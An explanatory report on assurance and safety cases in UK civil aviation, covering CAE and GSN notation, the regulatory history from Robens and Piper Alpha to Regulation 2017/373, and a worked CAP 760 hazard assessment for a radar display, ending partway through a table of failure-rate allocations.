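# Assurance Cases in UK Civil Aviation and Their Extension to Machine Learning

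## What is an assurance case, and who in UK aviation has to make one?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property, such as safety, security or reliability, in a stated context of use. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. Nuclear operators, railway signalling suppliers, offshore oil companies and the armed forces all write safety cases. In the UK, the organisations that run air traffic control also write them, overseen by the national aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). More recently, engineers have tried to write such cases for software that learns its behaviour from data, and for general-purpose AI.

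The Civil Aviation Authority's *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (CAP 1801, 2021), a guide for the officials who check safety cases in UK air traffic services, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, which makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in a particular use and a particular setting. The wording is older than the guide. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, written for the UK's armed forces, takes almost the same sentence from a Ministry of Defence standard.

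"Compelling" concerns the strength of the evidence, and "comprehensible" means that someone other than the author can follow the reasoning. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), by the Assurance Case Working Group of engineers and academics from the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), allows that an argument can be "valid" while some of its claims still lack evidence, although the case is then not yet sound. The CAA uses "valid" more loosely, to describe both whole cases and the safety targets inside them. The last part of the definition is needed because nobody can argue that a system is safe without saying where and for what. For example, a display that suits a quiet regional airport may be dangerous at Heathrow.

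### The parts of a case

Take an invented example, with invented figures. An approach control unit, which guides aircraft down towards an airport, wants to replace the screen on which its controllers see radar positions. Its top claim is that the new display is acceptably safe for approach control at this airport. No test can confirm or refute that sentence as it stands. Writers therefore break such claims into sub-claims, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes, until evidence bears on each one directly. Here there are two:

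- The display shows every aircraft within 200 metres of the position that the radar reports, and no more than two seconds late.
- If the picture freezes or disappears, controllers notice within five seconds and can keep aircraft apart without it.

For the first, the unit's engineers replay 40 hours of recorded radar data and log what appears on the screen. For the second, they freeze the picture without warning on twelve controllers in a simulator and describe what happens in a trial report. The log and the report are the evidence. The context is this airport, with up to 30 aircraft an hour and two controllers on duty. The assumption, which nobody tries to prove here, is that the radar data reaching the display is accurate.

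The argument is the reason for thinking that the two sub-claims together establish the top one. The unit's reason is that a display can endanger aircraft in only two ways, by showing a wrong position or by ceasing to show a live picture. This is false, because a display can also show two aircraft in the right places but swap their callsigns, so that a controller tells the wrong pilot to descend. More hours of replay would not repair the case, because the log compares only positions. The writer has to extend the first sub-claim to cover labels and then find evidence for it. The mistake in the argument is easy to spot once the reason is written down, but very hard to see in a stack of test reports. The Military Aviation Authority's manual describes argument without evidence as unfounded and evidence without argument as unexplained, a formulation borrowed from Tim Kelly, whose doctoral thesis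 at the University of York is a standard work on safety cases.

Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) names Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as the two most popular notations. CAE links each claim to its evidence through a stated argument, while GSN breaks a goal into smaller goals. The radar example can be drawn in either notation.

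| Part of the radar case | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| The display is acceptably safe here | Top claim | Top goal (rectangle) |
| Accurate picture; safe loss of picture | Sub-claims | Supporting goals |
| Argue over each way a display can endanger aircraft | Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) |
| There are no other ways | Side-claim | Assumption, or a further goal |
| Replay log; simulator report | Evidence | Solutions (circles) |
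| This airport, its traffic and staffing | "Other" node | Context |
| The incoming radar data is accurate | Assumption | Assumption (oval marked "A") |

The claim that there are no other ways deserves the most suspicion, and the notations treat it differently. In CAE it is a side-claim, which the writer has to justify. (*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* often omits side-claims from its outlines for brevity, but notes that a real case would need them.) The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) has a very similar statement in one of its samples, that the engineers have identified all credible hazards, and draws it as an assumption, which in GSN is a statement the author deliberately leaves without support. A GSN author could instead make it a goal and prove it, but the sample shows how easily the weakest step in a case can be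 left without evidence.

In GSN, a line with a solid arrowhead means "supported by", and one with a hollow arrowhead means "in the context of". Loops are not allowed, so a goal cannot support itself, even indirectly. A goal has to be a full sentence that could be true or false, while a solution is a noun phrase that points to a piece of evidence. An assumption attached to a goal holds for the whole argument underneath it.

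CAE instead restricts the reasoning to five kinds of step, which *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists as concretion, substitution, decomposition, calculation and evidence incorporation. The unit uses concretion when it defines "acceptably safe" in metres and seconds, and decomposition when it splits the top claim in two. The engineers would use substitution if they tested an identical display at the supplier's factory and applied the result to the one at the airport. Calculation works out one figure from others, and evidence incorporation links the replay log to the claim about accuracy.

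Putting an argument in either kind of diagram does not make it true, as the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states explicitly for GSN. Diagrams are also optional. A case can be presented in prose or tables, although long cases in prose are hard to read. Most people read the safety case report, which summarises the argument and refers to the evidence. The case itself is the whole body of argument and supporting material.

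### Hazard, risk and the functional system

The Military Aviation Authority's manual reduces a safety case to five questions: what is the system, what could go wrong, how bad could it be, what has been done about it, and what if it happens anyway? Most of the technical vocabulary relates to these questions.

The system here is a functional system, meaning the equipment, procedures and people that together deliver a service. It includes, for example, a screen, the air traffic controllers who use it and the procedure they follow if it goes blank. The Civil Aviation Authority also counts support systems such as training and data preparation, partly because people often overlook the need to assure changes to them. The organisation that runs the functional system is called the service provider.

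A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to an accident. For example, an aircraft shown in the wrong place on the screen is a hazard, and the collision that might follow is the accident. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A safety requirement states what a system must do, or how rarely it may fail in a given way, to keep a hazard's risk acceptable.

Suppose the unit will accept one collision from wrong positions in a billion hours of operation, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Suppose also that controllers, pilots and on-board collision alarms catch all but one in 10,000 wrong positions in time. Then the display may show an undetected wrong position at a rate of at most

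10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or once in 100,000 hours. That is a safety requirement, and it makes the 40 hours of replay look rather thin. If failures arrive at a steady rate and testers see none in *T* hours, the most they can say with 95% confidence is that the rate is below about 3/*T*. For 40 hours that comes to 0.075 per hour, some 7,500 times too high. To reach the requirement by testing alone the unit would need about 300,000 hours without a failure, which is 34 years of running day and night. So it has to look elsewhere as well. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* gives the design, the development process, prior experience and formal analysis as sources of evidence alongside testing.

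The CAA accepts a rate of occurrence, such as a failure rate, in place of a measure of risk if the provider can show that it is a valid proxy. For changes that alter the path from hazard to accident, it mostly expects a measure of risk. For example, if the same project also changed how the unit's controllers cross-check positions, the figure of one in 10,000 in the calculation would no longer hold, and the service could become less safe even if the display still met its requirement.

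### Which documents bind

Parliament and ministers make aviation law, not the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). The relevant regulation for air traffic services began as the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017). It covers anyone who provides air traffic management or air navigation services to general air traffic, and its requirements include safety assessment of changes to the functional system. The assessment criteria can be numerical, qualitative or both. The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU's aviation system at the end of 2020 and has since amended it, so the version on EU websites does not accurately state UK law, as the CAA's *Information on aviation law in the UK* warns.

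The CAA itself adopts the documents that rank below the regulation. Acceptable means of compliance (AMC) set out methods that the CAA has accepted in advance for meeting a requirement; a provider that prefers another method has to show that it works as well. Guidance material (GM) explains and interprets the requirements, and certification specifications are technical standards that a provider may choose to use. The Civil Aviation Authority (2021) describes both as non-binding.

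A CAP, or numbered CAA publication, has no fixed place in this ranking. It may contain requirements, guidance or policy, so a reader has to open it to find out how much force it has. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Guide to CAA Publication of various pieces of UK Aviation Law*, an earlier publishing system generated CAP numbers automatically, even for copies of the law, and nobody should cite law, AMC or GM by those numbers. CAP 1801 is guidance for assessors. It prescribes no format for a safety case, since the CAA designed the guidance to work on any safety argument, whatever its structure.

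### Who has to write one

In air traffic services, the service provider must make the safety case. Under CAP 1801, no part of a working functional system may change until a valid safety case shows that the risk will be acceptable. This applies whether or not the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) chooses to review the case. Engineers call it a change safety case because it covers both the changed service and the stages of making the change. In theory, it amends a larger case for everything the provider does. According to the CAA, the purpose of a safety case is first to convince the provider itself that the change will be safe, and then to communicate the reasons to others, such as its directors, the regulator or a court.

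Aerodrome operators write safety cases too. CAP 760, the CAA's 2006 guidance on hazard identification, risk assessment and safety cases, is for both them and air traffic service providers. (CAP 760 is also on the reading list of *Argument-based assurance cases*, in which the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, recommends the same kind of argument to developers who need to show that an AI system is fair.) Some drone operators also have to argue their safety to the CAA, using a risk assessment of their planned flights.

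For airliners, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a separate safety argument for their own part, and nobody owns an overall case. The Military Aviation Authority considers that this works because commercial flying, unlike military flying, happens in a stable and well-understood context. Regulators approve software on board an aircraft mainly under process standards such as DO-178C, which set out the activities that developers must carry out and record. A supplier selling the same image-recognition program for control towers and cockpits would have to justify it in two rather different ways.

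### What a machine learning component is

That image-recognition program is an example of a machine learning (ML) component, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from data and not from rules that programmers wrote out. Suppose its job is to find aircraft in pictures from a runway camera. The developers collect many thousands of pictures, and people mark where the aircraft are in each. The program, often a neural network, is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. It takes a picture and produces a guess. A formula called the loss function, *L*, scores how far the guess is from the marked answer, and the training procedure shifts every weight *w* slightly in the direction that lowers the score:

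*w* → *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many repetitions the guesses become good, and the developers measure their accuracy on pictures kept out of training. They then usually freeze the weights and install the result. A reviewer who doubts the first sub-claim about the radar display can ask to read the lines of code that place an aircraft on the screen. The camera program has no lines of code that define what an aircraft looks like, so the reviewer can examine only the weights and the pictures used to train them.

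## How did assurance cases become recommended practice?

Nobody can check the runway camera program line by line against a set of rules. British regulators faced milder versions of this problem long before machine learning, with reactors, oil platforms and air traffic software that changed faster than officials could write rules for them. Over about forty years, regulators shifted responsibility to the operators, who had to argue that their systems were safe.

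Until 1974 Britain governed safety at work mostly through separate rules for each industry, technology or activity. Officials tended to write these rules after accidents, and a typical rule specified the exact precaution to take. The Military Aviation Authority's manual explains that keeping such rules up to date with technology would have taken an impractical amount of work. In 1970 the government asked Lord Robens to lead a review, which led to the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The Act set broad goals and covered both an organisation's workers and other people its activities might harm. It did not require safety cases, but operators in dangerous industries increasingly used them to show that they complied.

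Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, use the example of a cliff to explain the difference between prescriptive and goal-based rules. Under a prescriptive rule, the landowner must put up a rail one metre high along the edge. Under a goal-based rule, the landowner must prevent people from falling over the edge, but may choose to do so with a rail, a fence or a closed path. The landowner must also show that the choice works, which is the purpose of a safety case.

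### Nuclear licensing

The nuclear industry had safety cases before the 1974 Act. In October 1957 a reactor caught fire and released radioactive material at Windscale in Cumberland, a site that no independent inspector had licensed. Parliament introduced licensing for commercial reactors two years later. According to the Military Aviation Authority, operators had to produce safety cases at every phase under the licensing regime of the Nuclear Installations Act 1965.

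Today, the conditions of each site's licence impose the duty. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the present regulator, directs its inspectors to conditions 14, 15 and 23, which concern safety documentation, periodic review and operating rules. The operator, not ONR, decides what a safety case contains and how detailed it is, based on the hazards. The inspector then judges whether the result is adequate.

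### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by Occidental. The fires that followed destroyed the platform, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. The government published his report on 12 November 1990, and the energy secretary, John Wakeham, summarised it to the Commons that afternoon (Hansard, 1990).

Cullen traced the disaster to communication failures and weak management control. Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe, and the company had not adequately trained the workers and managers on board for a major emergency. The Department of Energy had inspected Piper Alpha regularly and found individual faults, but the government had put too little effort into auditing how the company managed safety. The department had successfully prosecuted Occidental after an accident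 in which the permit-to-work system broke down. (A permit to work is a written authorisation for a job, which among other things lets one shift know what equipment another has taken out of use.) The department's investigators thought the same system might have failed again in 1988.

MPs disagreed about how bad the inspections had been. Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, said that the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and that Cullen had found their investigations so superficial that they were of little use. Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980 and that the department had raised their pay to attract more. Later in the session, he told another MP that Cullen had not questioned the effectiveness of the inspection system "in its own terms" but had looked at it more fundamentally. If Dobson was right, part of the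 problem was the number and training of inspectors, which a new kind of document would not have fixed.

The platform's water sprays are a better example of what was wrong with the rules. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) explains that the regulations required spray over the whole production deck. Pumps could lift only a limited amount of seawater to that height, so covering the whole deck required fine nozzles, which corrosion kept blocking. An effective system might have put out the first fire. An operator who had to argue that a fire would not spread could have proposed fewer, wider nozzles over the most dangerous equipment, but the regulations did not allow this.

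Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first, which Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date*, quote, was that each operator should have to submit a safety case for each of its installations. The case would cover:

- the company's system for managing safety;
- its controls on major hazards;
- a temporary refuge on the installation, and safe means of evacuation, escape and rescue.

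A new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. Existing installations had to submit theirs as soon as practicable. The operator would audit whether its staff followed the safety management system, and the regulator would check those audits. New regulations would mostly set goals, although Cullen expected some detailed prescriptive ones to remain. He also wanted offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator for workplaces on land.

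Most of this was not new. According to Dobson, a committee under J. H. Burgoyne had recommended goal-setting and a single agency ten years earlier, and the government had done almost nothing about it. Wakeham answered that most of the committee had been content to leave safety with his department. After Piper Alpha, the government accepted Cullen's proposals at once. Ministers made the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations in November 1992, and according to HSE they took effect on 31 May 1993, with some transitional arrangements.

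### Railways

British Rail had run the track, the signals and most of the trains, so one management could set the rules for all of them. Privatisation in the mid-1990s divided the work among dozens of companies, and no company could see the whole risk any longer. Under the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994, each operator had to write a safety case. Railtrack, which owned the track, assessed the train operators' cases, and HSE assessed Railtrack's.

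This arrangement was awkward because Railtrack was judging the safety of its own paying customers. New regulations in 2000 gave the job to HSE. In 2006 ministers replaced the operators' safety cases with safety certificates and authorisations, mainly to fit European law, but suppliers of electronic signalling still write safety cases under the European standard EN 50129.

### Defence standards 00-55 and 00-56

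The Ministry of Defence began by prescribing methods. In 1991 it issued interim versions of two standards, 00-55 on safety-critical software and 00-56 on hazard analysis. Under 00-55, contractors had to specify such software in formal mathematical notation and verify it by set methods. This was demanding for contractors writing their own software, and impractical when the ministry wanted to buy a finished commercial product whose manufacturer had never written a formal specification. In 1999 the ministry issued a policy on commercial software that relied on safety arguments instead, but it gave no detailed guidance on how to carry out the policy.

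In 2001, Penny and colleagues already counted parts of both standards as goal-based, and they reported that some contractors found it hard to put together a reasonable argument or convincing evidence. Safety experts were scarce, so firms hired outsiders who did not know the product or how its makers had built it. These experts often arrived after the design was finished and had to justify whatever they found. Sometimes the evidence did not exist. For example, a firm might have a list of faults from years of use but no record of the equipment's running hours, so nobody could work out a failure rate.

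The ministry nevertheless went further in 2004, when it rewrote 00-56, the source of the CAA's definition of a safety case, to set objectives and let contractors choose and defend their methods. For military aircraft, the MAA's *Regulatory Article 1205* calls for a case that the aircraft and its supporting systems are safe to operate and that people are operating them safely.

### From prose to diagrams

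Neither Cullen's recommendations nor the 1992 regulations settled how to present a safety argument. Early safety cases were mostly prose, often in many volumes, with the argument spread among descriptions of equipment and cross-references to test reports. A reader who wanted to know why the author believed a claim had to piece the reasons together, and sometimes there were none.

Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis at York, *Arguing Safety* (1998), tackled this with GSN, which his colleagues there had started to develop earlier in the decade. Kelly added a step-by-step method for building the diagrams from the top goal down, reusable outlines of common arguments called patterns, and a way to keep a case up to date. A diagram probably helps most with updating. If the supplier of the radar display in the earlier example issues a new version of its software, the replay log describes a display that the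 unit no longer has. In a prose case, someone has to search every chapter for claims that relied on the log, but in GSN an engineer can find those claims by following the lines upwards from the log.

Adelard, a London consultancy, published its own safety case manual in the same year, built on claims, arguments and evidence (CAE). The approach derives from a framework for software standards that Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and a co-author wrote for the Department of Trade and Industry in 1990. According to Penny and colleagues (Bloomfield among them), this was the first published version of the goal-based approach. CAE puts the argument in a separate place between the claim and the evidence, so missing reasoning leaves a visible gap. Penny and colleagues reproduce a sample case drawn with Adelard's software, in which one of the arguments reads, in full, "Historically safe". A reader could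 easily miss those two words in a long report, but in a separate box they look like weak support, and a reviewer can ask how many years of use they refer to and whether anyone recorded the accidents.

Long after both graphical notations were available, the Military Aviation Authority still found that military safety cases too often collected evidence without connecting it to the claim. Haddon-Cave, who had examined the same regime after the loss of a Nimrod aircraft, complained in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) that its safety cases were too long and obscurely worded. Good examples were also hard to find, since most safety cases are commercially confidential.

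### Why regulators wanted arguments

By 2001 the CAA was preparing to ask for this kind of argument for air traffic software. The clearest statement of the reasons is a paper by Penny and Eaton of the CAA and two co-authors from Adelard. It draws on the Robens and Cullen reports.

Under a prescriptive rule, a company that carries out every listed action has done its legal duty. If an accident happens anyway, people blame the rule and the officials who wrote it, so safety becomes the regulator's job in practice, although in law it is the company's. Because rules come from past experience, they can also be useless or even dangerous where engineers are doing something new. The people who design a new system understand it better than the regulator does, so they are best placed to make it safe. A rule also records best practice from when it was written. If practice improves and the rule stays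 the same, the company may have to use the worse method.

Penny and colleagues also had commercial reasons. Detailed national rules can keep out foreign suppliers, contrary to European agreements on open markets, and can raise the price or lower the quality of products. They would still keep prescription for minimum levels of safety and for equipment that has to work together. For example, two air traffic centres that exchange flight data need a common format.

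The argument from novelty seems strong, and it gets stronger the faster a technology changes. The argument from knowledge is weaker, because those who create a risk usually know it best but also have the most to gain from underestimating it. Occidental knew Piper Alpha better than any inspector and, as Dobson told the Commons, called it a well-run platform. Cullen's scheme therefore depends on a regulator who can refuse a case and knows enough to tell a good one from a bad one. Judging a case may be harder than measuring a rail. A provider who is free to choose its methods may rely on a standard from any industry, and the regulator has to make sure that each standard gives the same degree of assurance. Penny and colleagues' solution was for the regulator to limit which arguments are acceptable, which brings back some prescription at a higher level.

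None of this is evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. The CAA was drafting the new requirements with help from Adelard, which also had an interest in selling software for drawing arguments. The paper does acknowledge the practical difficulties and warns that the change could take several years.

### Air traffic services

Air traffic providers were already writing safety cases when Penny and colleagues described the system in 2001. Large organisations such as National Air Traffic Services approved their own under procedures the CAA had accepted and audited, while smaller ones usually submitted theirs to the CAA. Providers also had to meet the requirements of CAP 670, which the CAA first issued in April 1998. However, there was no settled way to argue about software in a safety case.

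The CAA filled the gap with SW 01, a section of CAP 670 that sets objectives for software assurance and lets providers choose how to meet them. York Software Ltd helped to produce the first draft, and Adelard and CSE International helped with later ones. The CAA's *Guidance for Producing SW 01 Safety Arguments for COTS Equipment* (2010) dates SW 01 to December 2002, before the second issue of the whole document, the CAA's *CAP 670 Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2003), which is dated 12 June 2003. The glossary in that issue takes its definition of a hazard from Defence Standard 00-55, a small sign of how much the aviation rules drew on the military ones.

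EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates air traffic management in Europe, was working on the same problem. It issued its rules as numbered safety regulatory requirements, or ESARRs. ESARR 3 required providers to have a safety management system that included risk assessment. ESARR 4, from 2001, expanded on this by requiring a provider planning a change to assess the risks from people, procedures and equipment together, including how they affect one another. A new radar display and a new procedure for using it might each be harmless alone but dangerous in combination, which separate assessments would miss.

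Software got its own requirement in EUROCONTROL's *ESARR 6 Software in ATM Systems* (2003), adopted on 6 November 2003 and due to take effect within three years. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets world standards, had nothing comparable for EUROCONTROL to copy. Each provider had to set up a system for assuring its software and give the national authority arguments and assurances that:

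- the software requirements were correct and traceable;
- the software met them, with more confidence where a failure would be more serious;
- nothing else in the software made the service less safe.

All the evidence had to come from "a known executable version of the software", so that a provider could not test one version and install another. That phrase and most of its sentence also appear in the draft of SW 01 that Penny and colleagues printed in 2001. The British text probably influenced the European one, although EUROCONTROL's first working draft dates from January 2001 and the two groups may have been sharing material.

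ESARR 6 did not name a software standard that providers could follow to comply. EUROCONTROL left each country to write the requirement into its own rules. Within the European Union, *Commission Regulation (EC) No 482/2008* of 30 May 2008 made that step unnecessary because, as an EU regulation, it applied directly. It required air navigation providers to have a software safety assurance system.

Providers now had a legal duty to justify their software, but little help in doing so. A year later EUROCAE, which writes technical standards for European aviation, published *Guidelines for ANS Software Safety Assurance* (2009) on how to satisfy ESARR 6 and the new regulation. The guidelines cover the processes that produce evidence but explicitly leave out how to turn that evidence into a safety argument. In the UK, the CAA found that everyone agreed with the principles behind SW 01 but that providers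 did not know how to meet its objectives. It published its first guidance on standard commercial equipment in September 2008, almost six years after SW 01. According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, standards in general often require assurance but give little guidance on how to demonstrate it.

Regulation (EU) 2017/373, dated 1 March 2017, repealed the separate regulation on software and applied from 2 January 2020. Software now comes under the same assessment as any other change to the functional system. The CAA's *CAP 670* (2019) still contained SW 01 in June 2019, before the new regulation applied.

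The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 kept Regulation 2017/373 in UK law at the end of 2020, along with most other directly applicable EU law. Regulation 482/2008 was no longer in force by then, so the Act did not retain it.

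## What must a safety case for an air traffic service or aerodrome contain?

Under rule ATS.OR.205 of Regulation 2017/373, an air traffic service provider that notifies the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) of a change to its functional system must assess how safe the change is. It must then give assurance, "with sufficient confidence, via a complete, documented, and valid argument", that the change will meet its safety criteria and keep meeting them. The current wording is in the CAA's *Compliance Matrix UK Regulation (EU) No 2017/373 Organisational Requirements* (2026), a checklist on which providers record which procedure deals with each rule.

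The term "safety case" comes from AMC1 ATS.OR.205(a)(2), an acceptable means of compliance with the rule, and does not appear in the rule itself. Under this AMC, the provider should document its assurance in a safety case. The regulation defines acceptable means of compliance as non-binding, but the CAA tells providers to read "should" in them as "shall" unless it has approved an alternative. A provider therefore needs CAA approval before using a different document.

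The assessment has to cover every part of the functional system that changes, the way those parts interact with everything that stays the same, the switch from the old arrangement to the new one, and any planned way of working with part of the system out of action. ATS.OR.205(b) lists what it must include:

- the hazards;
- the safety criteria, with reasons for choosing them;
- an analysis of the risks;
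- a comparison of those risks with the criteria, and measures to reduce any that are too high;
- a check that the assessment covered the whole change and that the change meets the criteria;
- monitoring criteria, which will show whether the service stays safe once it is running.

A safety criterion is a standard that the change must meet. Under ATS.OR.210(c), the criteria together must predict that the functional system will be as safe after the change as it was before. If it will be less safe, the provider must argue that later improvements will make up for a temporary reduction in safety, or that the change has other benefits if the reduction is permanent. The criteria must also rule out unacceptable risk and support safety improvements wherever reasonably practicable. A proxy for risk, such as a failure rate, must have a causal link to the harm, be sufficiently independent of the other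 proxies, and be measurable.

Monitoring criteria set out what to check once the system is in service to confirm that the safety case still holds. In the radar display example, the safety case is based on traffic of up to 30 aircraft an hour, so the approach unit should count them. If traffic grows to 40, part of the case no longer applies, even if the display has never failed.

Companies that supply radar data, weather reports or aeronautical data usually cannot judge how controllers will use this information. Rule ATM/ANS.OR.C.005 therefore requires them to carry out a narrower assessment, called a safety support assessment.

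| | Air traffic service provider | Other service provider |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules | ATS.OR.205 and ATS.OR.210 | ATM/ANS.OR.C.005 |
| What the argument must establish | The change meets its safety criteria and will keep meeting them | The service behaves, and will keep behaving, only as specified in its stated context |
| What monitoring must show | The service still meets the safety criteria | The service still behaves as specified |
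| Document | Safety case | Safety support case |

The approach unit's case assumed that the radar data reaching its display was accurate. If another company supplies that data, that company's safety support case should contain the evidence for the assumption. Under ATM/ANS.OR.A.045, providers whose changes affect one another must agree on any assumptions they share. The accompanying means of compliance also calls for an overarching argument that the combined change is safe.

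Rule ATM/ANS.OR.B.010 requires the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) to approve a provider's procedures for managing changes before the provider uses them. According to the CAA's *Change management and change notification process*, even new shift patterns for key staff count as changes if they could affect safety. Providers do not need to notify the CAA of manufacturers' upgrades that leave the operating parameters unchanged. The provider decides whether an upgrade qualifies, and a wrong decision could leave the CAA unaware of a new hazard.

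Providers can use CAP 760, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification, Risk Assessment* (2010), to work out how to find hazards and how rare a failure has to be, which the regulation does not explain. The CAA took its seven-step method from a manual by the International Civil Aviation Organization. International standards require aerodrome operators to assess changes too, and CAP 760's examples include moving a taxiway, admitting a new type of aircraft and changing the fire and rescue procedures.

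### Steps 1 and 2: the system and its hazards

The radar display can show two aircraft in the right places with their callsigns swapped. The example below applies all seven steps to this hazard. The limits and classes are the CAA's, but the failure rates, trial results and shares are invented.

In step 1 the unit describes the display, its purpose, its surroundings and its boundaries. The boundaries have to be wide enough, because the unit will not find hazards outside them in later steps. For example, the callsign on a label comes from a separate system that matches each aircraft's transponder code to a flight plan. If the unit described only the screen, it could miss every callsign swap that starts in that system.

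In step 2 the unit looks for hazards by searching old incident reports, holding a brainstorming session, and going through the system part by part, asking how each could fail. The UK Civil Aviation Authority recommends brainstorming before the part-by-part analysis, because people think more freely when they do not yet know the details. It suggests at most six participants, including a controller and a pilot who ideally have not worked on the project. Nobody may dismiss an idea during the session.

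The unit enters the swap in its hazard log, a record of each hazard, its consequences and what the unit has done about them. The worst consequence is a collision, but a near collision gets its own entry because a less severe outcome can carry more risk if it is much more likely.

### Steps 3 to 5: severity, likelihood and tolerability

Step 3 gives each consequence a severity and step 4 a likelihood. In step 5 the unit looks up the combination in a table. The UK Civil Aviation Authority offers this one as an example:

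| Severity | Extremely improbable: under 10⁻⁹ per hour | Extremely remote: 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ | Remote: 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | Reasonably probable: 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | Frequent: 10⁻³ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Review | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious incident | Acceptable | Review | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Major incident | Acceptable | Acceptable | Review | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
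| Significant incident | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Review | Unacceptable |
| No immediate effect | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Review |

"Review" means that the provider must look for ways to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). If the risk is still rated "Review" afterwards, the person ultimately accountable for safety in the organisation has to endorse it. No accident is rated "acceptable", however rare. Providers may draw up their own table, but they have to justify its figures to the CAA.

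A collision is clearly an accident, but under CAP 760 a near collision could be classified in either of two ways. The glossary defines a near collision that requires an avoiding manoeuvre as a serious incident, but the severity table also describes a major incident as one that has led to a near collision. The choice between "serious" and "major" changes the tolerable rate by a factor of 100. A current means of compliance, AMC2 ATS.OR.205(b)(3), calls for a scheme that assigns every harmful effect to a single category, so a provider would probably have to tighten the CAA's definitions before using them. The unit here classifies a near collision as a serious incident.

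For the likelihood, suppose that controllers try the new display alongside the old one for 3,000 hours and see three swaps, or 10⁻³ per hour. The unit then draws an event tree, a diagram of what has to go wrong next:

- in one swap in 10, a controller gives an instruction to the wrong aircraft before anyone notices;
- one such instruction in 10 puts two aircraft on conflicting paths;
- in one conflict in 10, the controllers fail to separate them in time, which produces a near collision;
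- in one near collision in 100, the pilots and on-board alarms fail as well, and the aircraft collide.

Multiplying along the tree gives

near collisions: 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁶ per hour,

collisions: 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ per hour.

Both are unacceptable. (Had the unit called the near collision a major incident, that entry would have needed only a review.)

The UK Civil Aviation Authority tells providers to add up the probabilities of all hazards with the same consequence, because assessing each hazard separately can understate the risk. Suppose the log contains five hazards that could end in a collision. If each causes just under 10⁻⁹ collisions per hour, each is classed as "Review", but the total is almost 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is unacceptable.

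For providers that have estimated likelihoods only in words, CAP 760 gives a rule of thumb that it takes more than 50 "extremely remote" hazards to make the total "remote". This is optimistic, because 50 hazards total less than 10⁻⁷ per hour only if they average less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ each, which is near the bottom of the "extremely remote" class. Two hazards at 5 × 10⁻⁸ each are enough to reach that limit. A provider with numerical estimates should add them instead of using the rule.

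The CAA based its table loosely on ESARR 4's limit of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour. An air traffic unit controlling ten aircraft accumulates ten flight hours in every hour of operation, so the same limit is equivalent to 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per operating hour.

### Step 6: sharing out the failure rate

CAP 760 also allows the provider to work backwards, from the severity of an accident to a rate that designers can aim for. The unit starts with the limit of 10⁻⁹ collisions per hour and divides it equally among its five hazards, which leaves 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for swapped callsigns. By the event tree, one swap in 100,000 ends in a collision. The tolerable rate of swaps is therefore

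2 × 10⁻¹⁰ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or once in 50,000 hours. (The earlier calculation for wrong positions used the whole 10⁻⁹ on one hazard. With a fifth of it, the display may show an undetected wrong position only 2 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, not 10⁻⁵.)

The trial's rate was 50 times too high. Under step 6 the unit can redesign the system, change procedures or staffing, train people, prepare for emergencies or, as a last resort, stop the operation. It decides to add a check that compares each label with the callsign the aircraft transmits and alerts the controller if they differ. The engineers expect the check to miss one swap in 100.

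The unit then divides the 2 × 10⁻⁵ among the parts of the system that could cause a swap. The UK Civil Aviation Authority notes that some safety requirements break down into smaller ones that together satisfy the larger one, but it leaves the division to the provider. In military air traffic control, however, the first part of an equipment safety case should set out how tolerable each risk is and how the "safety budget" is split, under *RA3132 Issue 5*.

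| Cause of the swap | Swaps allowed per hour | Undetected swaps per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking software confuses two aircraft whose paths cross | 10 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Controller attaches a label to the wrong aircraft | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Flight plan system matches the wrong callsign to a code | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
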